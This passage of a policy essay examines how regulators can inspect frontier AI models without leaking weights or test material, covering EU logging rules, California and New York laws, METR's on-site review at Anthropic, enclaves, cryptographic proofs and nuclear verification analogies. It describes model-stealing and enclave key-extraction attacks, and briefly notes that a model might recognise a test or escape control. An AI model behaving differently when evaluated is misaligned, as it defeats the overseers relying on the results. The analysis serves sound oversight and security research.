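CCIA Europe adds that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity, and that data protection or financial rules may also require logs. A developer that obeyed the Commission could therefore face action from another regulator. CCIA Europe suggests using controlled test environments that keep the logs running.

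Both sides describe a real danger, and the kind of log matters a great deal, as the example of a stolen account shows. Suppose an inspector has access to a model's two terabytes of weights but normally takes away only 50 megabytes of results a day. On Friday night, a thief in another country uses the inspector's login and starts copying the weights at 100 gigabytes an hour.

If logging were on, an automatic alarm could detect the unusual location and the large transfer within half an hour. By then the thief would have 50 gigabytes, or 2.5% of the file. The developer could then close the account, warn the Commission and trace which files the thief had opened.

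With logging off, the thief could copy the weights in 20 hours, and the inspector would return to work on Monday and see nothing unusual. The Commission's own records would not show the theft if the thief had connected directly to the developer. If the weights appeared online a month later, nobody could easily tell whether they came from the inspector's account, an employee or a separate hack, so the Commission might be unable to prove its innocence.

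Logs don't stop a theft unless somebody acts on them in time. When attackers got into the Commission's cloud account in March 2026, its security centre received the first alerts five days later. That delay would have given this thief enough time to copy the weights six times. The logs would still help investigators afterwards, but the developer would also need a limit on how much data can leave, which works even when logging is off. Article 2 forbids constraints that impede the evaluation, but the limit would be hard to challenge on that ground because test results take up little space.

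Suppose there is a 3% chance that somebody steals an inspector's login during a long evaluation and tries to copy the weights. If monitored logs stop 80% of such attempts, and other defences would stop only 10% without them, the chance that the weights are stolen is 0.6% with the logs and 2.7% without. If a missed fault and a stolen model would do equal harm, switching off the logs is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding and correcting a serious fault by more than 2.1 percentage points. It might do so at a developer that has cheated before, but at most developers a less drastic measure would probably achieve the same.

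The less drastic measure is to keep session logs separate from content logs. Session logs record who connected, from where and for how long, and how much data left the system. Content logs record the prompts and answers.

| | All logs on | All logs off | Session logs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | An alarm can stop the transfer | The thief may finish unnoticed | An alarm can stop the transfer |
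| A thief uses the account to get help with hacking | The developer can see the requests | The developer sees nothing | The developer sees unusual hours or volume |
| The developer wants to know what the inspectors are testing | It can read every prompt | It knows little beyond the fact of an evaluation | It can see when they work and how much they use |
| An inspector misuses the access | The records show what the inspector did | The developer has no record | The records show that something unusual happened |

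Session logs would protect the weights nearly as well as full logs and keep most of the test questions secret. They would also avoid leaving a copy of the prompts that defeat the model's safeguards in the developer's log store, where a thief could take it. Their main weakness is that they could miss a patient thief who makes a few requests during office hours and looks like the inspector.

An agreed protocol could deal with that thief by encrypting a record of the contents so that reading it requires two keys, one held by the Commission and the other by the developer. They would open the record together after an alarm or a suspected leak. BSA doesn't describe its own protocol in this detail, but this version would meet its stated concern. It would also meet Uuk's if the Commission could refuse to open the record during the tests.

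The final regulation allows for such an arrangement, because the Commission may switch logs off only "to the extent necessary". If session logs don't reveal the tests, it is hard to justify switching the logs off as necessary.

Even with logging turned off, the developer would know which account is the regulator's, so inspectors would still need to check that the developer isn't giving them a better-behaved version of the model.

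### Confidential reports in California and New York

American state laws on frontier AI involve material that is much less sensitive. The laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American think tank AEI. State offices mostly receive written reports, so they don't hold model weights that could be stolen or leaked.

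California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and both allow redactions. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives the grounds for redacting a published transparency report in New York. The table compares the RAISE Act with SB 53 as California passed it in 2025.

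| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another legal duty | The same |
| What the developer must do if it redacts | Describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years | Justify the redaction and keep records |
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
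| Reports exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and certain employees' reports | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use |
| Security risks when the office passes a report on | It must "strongly consider" them | It may consider them |

Under SB 53, a California developer that redacts its framework keeps the full version, and the state doesn't automatically receive it. This makes *p* very small, since a hacker who breaks into the state's office won't find the full version there. But *d*, the chance that access leads to a corrected fault, is also small if officials read only what the public reads, because they would have no reason to ask about a redaction unless they suspected it hid something. Public and private versions can differ in ways that matter for safety. In the Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed, the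 private version was less certain than the public one on a point that affected a safety threshold.

The state offices receive some things that the public doesn't. An assessment of risk from internal use might describe an unreleased model's abilities and the safeguards that the developer has switched off for its own staff. Without an exemption from public-records law, a competitor could request the document, and so could a foreign intelligence service that used a local resident or company as a front. The exemptions prevent such requests from succeeding, but they don't stop the same service from hacking the office.

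They also keep journalists and researchers from checking whether the state responded well to a report. New York partly makes up for this by requiring its office to publish anonymised and combined information about incidents every year from 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity. A reader who learns that one developer's agents broke into an online repository of models will know which company it was.

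New York's office can also send the reports it receives to other government bodies. It must consider sending them to the state's attorney general, and the text published by the New York State Senate exempts reports shared with other government bodies from the state's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan's main reason is that the most serious risks may appear before a model's release, while its developer is using it internally with fewer safeguards. Without sharing, one state's office might see a warning that the others miss.

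A shared platform would probably be safer than emailing reports around the country, since the breach at the American bank regulator exposed examination data through staff mailboxes. It could also record who opened each report and remove access when somebody changed jobs. But a single intrusion might expose every state's reports, and one careless user could let an attacker in. If 50 states each gave ten people access, an attacker would have 500 logins to try.

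New York can exempt a report from its own public-records law, but not from the law of another state that receives a copy, so someone whose request is refused in New York could try again in that state. To prevent this, states that join the platform would need to adopt matching exemptions or read reports on the platform without downloading them, although some public-records laws might still cover a document that officials can only view.

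Existing rules might also reduce the number of copies. All three states let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If a single federal report replaced three state ones, fewer offices would hold the material. But the states would then depend on the federal government to share its findings, and in 2026 it would not even publish the rules of its own testing framework.

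A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to examine how developers build models and would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The present confidentiality rules suit an office that mainly stores reports. If the office also collected auditors' findings about code or model internals, those findings would need stronger protection than an exemption from records requests.

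### Attackers who ignore the law

A confidentiality duty mainly deters people whom a court can reach. An expert who sells an AI developer's secrets may lose their appointment and face legal action, but a hacker working for a foreign state from inside that state risks very little. Even when the law can reach a thief, it usually acts after the loss. For example, Linwei Ding took Google's files in 2022 and 2023, and a jury convicted him in 2026.

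Compensation also comes too late to protect a model's weights, because the thief would still have them after the developer was paid. Under the EU treaties, a developer can sue an EU institution for damage it unlawfully causes. The developer would have to show that the leak came from the Commission, which would be difficult if the Commission had ordered the logs switched off.

Duties to collect less, delete sooner and keep material on site are more useful, because they change what an attacker can find. They work only if the regulator carries them out. The American chemical security programme was still holding plants' files six months after its legal authority expired. An official can also delete a file from a shared folder but forget the copies in backups, on laptops and in email.

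Lawmakers could make these duties easier to enforce by requiring a regulator to reach a stated security level before it receives a model's weights, and to let an outside team attack its systems every year to test them. A separate body could check that the regulator has deleted old material, including backups. The AI Act's general wording on adequate security allows all of these measures, but neither Article 78 nor the new implementing regulation specifically requires any of them.

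## Whether regulators can inspect without receiving the material

If a regulator never receives a model's weights, it can't lose them or forget to delete them. Four methods let inspectors examine an AI system while its owner keeps the weights. Inspectors can query the model remotely, through an interface that also shows some of its internals. They can visit the owner and work on its machines. They can run a test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs programs on data hidden from the machine's owner, and take away only the result. The owner can also give them a cryptographic proof, a file that shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer.

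| Method | What a corrupt inspector could pass on | Whom or what the two sides must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Answers, some internals, prompts that defeat the safeguards | The owner, to connect the inspector to the right model |
| Inspection on site | Whatever fits in a notebook or a memory | The owner to show everything, and the inspector to keep quiet |
| Secure enclave | Results, and anything that can be worked out from many results | The maker of the processor |
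| Cryptographic proof | The answers to the questions asked | The software that makes and checks the proof |

### Remote access to internals

With remote access, the inspector sends a prompt to the owner's server, which runs the model and returns its answer with other data, such as the probability of each word or the activations of one layer. The inspector can also send examples for fine-tuning and then query the altered model. This access is enough for most of the tests that Charnock and colleagues list, and it mainly requires engineers' time to build and guard the interface.

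The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, lets researchers read and change the activations of even a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, without having a copy. Developers of closed models have allowed less access. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text the models write while reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This is much more access than customers get, but a model's written reasoning does not show its activations.

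Some internals reveal part of the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this using the scores a model gives to each possible next word. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers. In its last step, it multiplies that list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every word it knows. If the summary has 4,000 numbers and the model knows 100,000 words, every list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,000 patterns. An attacker who collects slightly more than 4,000 lists of scores can count the patterns, which reveals the length of the summary, and can then reconstruct most of the information in the table. The attack worked on two small OpenAI models and cost under $20. The table is only a small part of a large model, and OpenAI changed its interface afterwards.

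Activations are also large, which makes it harder to limit how much data leaves. If one layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a 1,000-token transcript produces 16 megabytes of activations, and a limit of 100 megabytes a day would allow only six transcripts. If the inspector needs only the average activations for each transcript, 100 transcripts come to 1.6 megabytes. The owner's server could reduce this further by running the inspector's lie-detecting probe itself and returning one score per transcript.

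The inspector can't tell from the answers whether the server is running the model that customers use.

### The Huawei centre

Britain faced a similar problem with telephone equipment. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where engineers examined the source code of products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid the engineers, but they held British security clearances. From 2014 a board led by British cybersecurity officials oversaw the work.

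The inspectors found serious faults. The board's 2019 report described one product with 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have to find and replace many copies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, attributed the faults to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them.

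The board could nevertheless give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long run. One reason was that the engineers could not generally confirm that the code they read was the code running on British networks. Software companies translate source code into a form that machines can run, and Huawei's process for doing this was too disorderly to produce the same result when repeated.

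AI inspectors can avoid part of this problem by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes it completely. If the inspected model and the live model have the same hash, they are the same file. But somebody has to calculate the hash on the live machine, and an owner who wanted to cheat could report the inspected model's hash instead.

Like Russia's reviews of Western software, the centre could have helped a state to spy. Its engineers knew about unfixed flaws in equipment that other countries used, and they reported to a body inside an agency that also hacks foreign networks. Huawei accepted this arrangement in return for access to the British market. In 2020 the government ordered networks to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had made the company's future chip supply uncertain.

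### METR inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a fuller test of on-site inspection for AI. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 person-weeks of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

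Anthropic's terms for outside review changed during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as its risk team, and gave up any veto over their risk analysis. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

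As in any on-site inspection, a corrupt evaluator could still pass on what they remember. Outside attackers have also targeted METR. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR describes both incidents as near-misses and believes the attackers got nothing sensitive (METR, 2026). Working on Anthropic's hardware keeps the evidence off METR's own network.

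People who read widely inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to test for. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". The mistake was small, but the survey was one of the main pieces of evidence, and an automated test of the model would not have covered it.

The public learns much less this way. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, but calls this substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's main conclusions but regrets that Anthropic redacted material on a crucial point, whether any bottleneck will stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to keeping such evidence secret. There are no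 settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator, unlike an accountant, has no accepted standard to check a company's claim against. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't argue about it and no standard will develop.

METR's account of the redacted evidence supports her. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the secrecy by saying that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A regulator could reduce the loss by having a second team read the same evidence separately. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would learn whether two groups of experts had reached the same conclusion.

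### A signed number from an enclave

Regulators can answer some questions without anyone reading the material. Suppose a border agency uses a model to decide which travellers officers should question, and a regulator wants to know how often the model is wrong. The agency has records of 200,000 travellers whom officers chose at random and checked thoroughly, so it knows which of them warranted questioning.

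1. The regulator writes a short program that picks 1,000 records at random, runs the model on each, compares the answers with what officers found and counts the errors. The agency reads the program to make sure that it outputs only the count.
2. A machine loads the program into an enclave. The processor calculates the program's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement of exactly which program is running is called an attestation. Both sides check that the hash is that of the program they agreed on.
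3. The enclave creates two new keys, one that locks data and one that unlocks it, and puts the locking key in the attestation. The agency uses it to encrypt the model and the records before sending them in. The unlocking key never leaves the enclave.
4. The program runs and finds 37 errors.
5. The enclave signs a statement containing the hashes of the model, the program and the records, together with the number 37. It then shuts down and its memory clears.

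The regulator learns that the model was wrong about 3.7% of the sample, which puts the true rate between about 2.5% and 5%. The regulator also has a hash to compare with the model in use at the border. If the border machines also have enclaves, they can attest to the hash themselves, a check the engineers in Banbury lacked.

A spy who bribed the inspector would learn almost nothing about the model. Each audit produces an error count from 0 to 1,000, which carries about ten bits of information. Even if the inspector slipped in a program that disguised pieces of the model as error counts, extracting a five-megabyte model would take about four million audits.

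An enclave can't verify that the records are accurate and complete. If the agency had removed records of its worst mistakes from the archive, the result would be wrong but still have a valid signature. The regulator would have to visit and compare some of the records with the officers' original reports.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of this process for language models. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in enclaves rented from Amazon. The enclaves had no graphics chips and little memory, so the researchers had to compress the model, which lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 51%. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost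 on the graphics chip. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, but this matches the researchers' figure for the same kind of processor without an enclave.) The researchers expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves would bring the extra cost down to about five times.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, also piloted the method with the UK government's AI institute and Anthropic, using a graphics chip with an enclave. The institute wanted to keep its test questions secret, and Anthropic wanted the same for its model. The pilot used stand-ins for both, with GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of Claude. It showed that the procedure works between a company and a government body, but it did not test a model worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues also complain that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

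For customers who want privacy, commercial hosts have since run open models with hundreds of billions of parameters in enclaves that span several graphics chips. So model size is less of a barrier to audits than it was in 2024.

The hardware is the weak point. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment, connected between a processor and its memory, to extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge a result. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company has if the audit runs in its own data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hardware could let auditors run sophisticated tests without direct access to weights, but lists protection against tampering by states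 as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the machine should be in a building that neither the company nor the regulator controls alone.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips. This makes a result harder to forge but the model easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one chip. If each of three chips has an independent 2% chance of being broken, an attacker has a 0.0008% chance of being able to forge all three results, but the chance that the model leaks from at least one chip rises to almost 6%.

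### What repeated questions give away

Two error counts can together expose information about a single person. Suppose a corrupt inspector asks how many errors the model made on 1,000 records and gets 37, then asks about the same set without one of the records and gets 36. The model was wrong about that record. If it belongs to a courier whom officers caught in a random check, a gang working with the inspector now knows that the model would have let the courier through, and can send others with the same profile.

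A rule that every set must contain at least 500 records wouldn't prevent this, since both sets are much larger. Without such a rule, the inspector could work faster by asking about half of the records, then half of whichever part contains an error, and so on. This usually finds an error within ten questions.

One remedy is for the two sides to agree on a short list of questions before the audit, and for the program to reject any others. The program can also draw the sample itself and keep it fixed, so that the inspector can't leave out a particular traveller. The drawback is that a surprising answer often raises a new question. An inspector who finds a 3.7% error rate will want to know whether it is higher for some nationalities, and may have to negotiate a second list.

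Another is to add noise. The program adds a small random number to the count, so that 37 might come out as 35 or 40. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in 2006, called differential privacy. For any two sets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any answer *a*, the program must satisfy

Pr(*a* from *D*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(*a* from *D′*).

The smaller *ε* is, the less any answer can depend on one record. With *ε* = 0.5, a standard way to meet the condition is to add random noise to the count, which leaves the answer within three of the true count about 78% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was wrong about the courier could raise that to at most 62% after seeing the answer. The regulator loses very little accuracy, because the random choice of 1,000 travellers already makes the count uncertain by about 12 either way.

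Noise doesn't protect a record if the inspector can repeat a question and get fresh noise each time, because the noise averages out. After 100 answers about each of the two sets, the averages would differ by about one, which would expose the courier's record. The *ε* values of separate answers add up, so the agency should set a total for the whole audit. A total of 2 would allow four answers at 0.5 each. The program can also store its answers and return the same one to anybody who repeats a question.

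Noise distorts results most for small groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 travellers have a certain nationality and the model is wrong about four of them, noise of three could change the reported error rate from 8% to 2% or 14%. The regulator would need a much larger sample of that group, which the archive may not have.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip's maker. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the owner to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner produces a proof that those weights produced that answer from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns nothing else about the weights.

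Somebody can check a calculation without repeating it or seeing all of its inputs. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking such a multiplication takes far less work than doing it. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, one can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*. If *C* is wrong, one test misses the mistake at most half of the time, and 40 tests with separately chosen random lists all miss it less than once in a trillion. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also hide the numbers.

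For years these proofs were too slow for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described a provable version of a DeepSeek model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) estimated that the best proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare.

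*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports test results for FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Making a proof took about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. One chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof of a 1,024-token request was 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds.

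At that speed, one chip could prove the answers to 1,000 test questions of that length in under three hours, so it would be practical for a regulator to require proofs for a whole test. Proving every answer a company gives its customers would take too much computing, but the regulator could check a random sample instead. If the company secretly used a different model for one answer in 100, a regulator that demanded proofs for 500 randomly chosen past answers would have a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. The company would have to record a hash of each answer when it gives the answer, so that it couldn't change the answers after learning which ones the regulator had picked.

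Inspection still depends on trusting the software. Anthropic's team has described its method in a paper, a computer-checked formal version and the code that runs, but it doesn't promise that the three agree. Inspectors or outside experts would have to compare them by hand.

A proof also covers very little. It can show that customers get the model the regulator tested, which a remote inspector couldn't otherwise know. But it doesn't show that the test was good, that the model didn't recognise it as a test, or that the company has no other model it hasn't committed to.

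### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear weapons inspectors have worked on the same problem since the Cold War. An inspector can check that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light.

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an information barrier for plutonium from weapons. It checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They never used it in real inspections, and no treaty yet relies on one to verify warheads.

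The host worries that the device might secretly store the measurements, and the inspector worries that it might always show green. One solution is to build ten identical devices and let the inspector use one at random and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one, the inspector would have a 90% chance of finding it. Inspectors of AI systems could check the machines used for enclave audits in the same way, though taking apart a modern processor reveals far less than taking apart a radiation detector.

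In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is real without ever recording its secret design. Inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a row of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that will bring the total to 1,000 if the warhead is real. Where a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through, for example, the host loads 700. If the warhead is real, every detector reads about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through at that same detector would produce a reading of 1,150.

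The host could cheat by loading numbers that suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object and which to use on a warhead known to be real, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. A host who has prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in one round and a 97% chance after five. Researchers tested the method in 2016 on patterns of metal cubes instead of warheads.

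### When inspection itself is the threat

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom limit their weapons because inspection forces them to reveal too much. A rival needs to see enough to detect cheating, but what it sees also helps it plan an attack. A deal is possible only if inspection can detect cheating without revealing more than the inspected state can safely disclose. Coe and Vaynman find that this condition was often not met in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

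Enclaves, proofs and information barriers are meant to reduce *a*. They can do so when both sides agree on what to measure and have the object in front of them. A regulator can then learn a border model's error rate, or check whether a company serves the model it submitted, without seeing anything that would help a spy copy the model.

Methods that let regulators inspect a system without receiving the material don't help when the result itself is dangerous. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Even a green light confirming that he had no weapons would have revealed that weakness to Iran. Similarly, a signed statement that a model used to detect smugglers at the border misses 40% of them is useful to smugglers however safely the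 regulator obtained it, so the regulator still has to guard the result.

These methods also do not find what the owner has hidden. An enclave tests only the model that somebody loads into it, and a state that wanted to break an agreement would train another model elsewhere. To look for hidden models, inspectors need to visit data centres, question staff and examine records of computing power, which raises *a* again. O'Gara and colleagues hope that chips could one day report how their owners use them, but a state that owned the chips would have a strong incentive to tamper with them.

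Unlike an arms inspector, a regulator doesn't need the consent of the companies it inspects. Even if *a* is greater than *b* for a domestic company, the law can require the inspection, and the company bears the risk. Coe and Vaynman's argument applies more strongly when a foreign government owns the system or can stop the developer from cooperating. How much an owner can safely reveal also depends on who is inspecting. Anthropic could show METR how it uses its computing power partly because METR doesn't build competing models, and it probably wouldn't have shown the same records to OpenAI.
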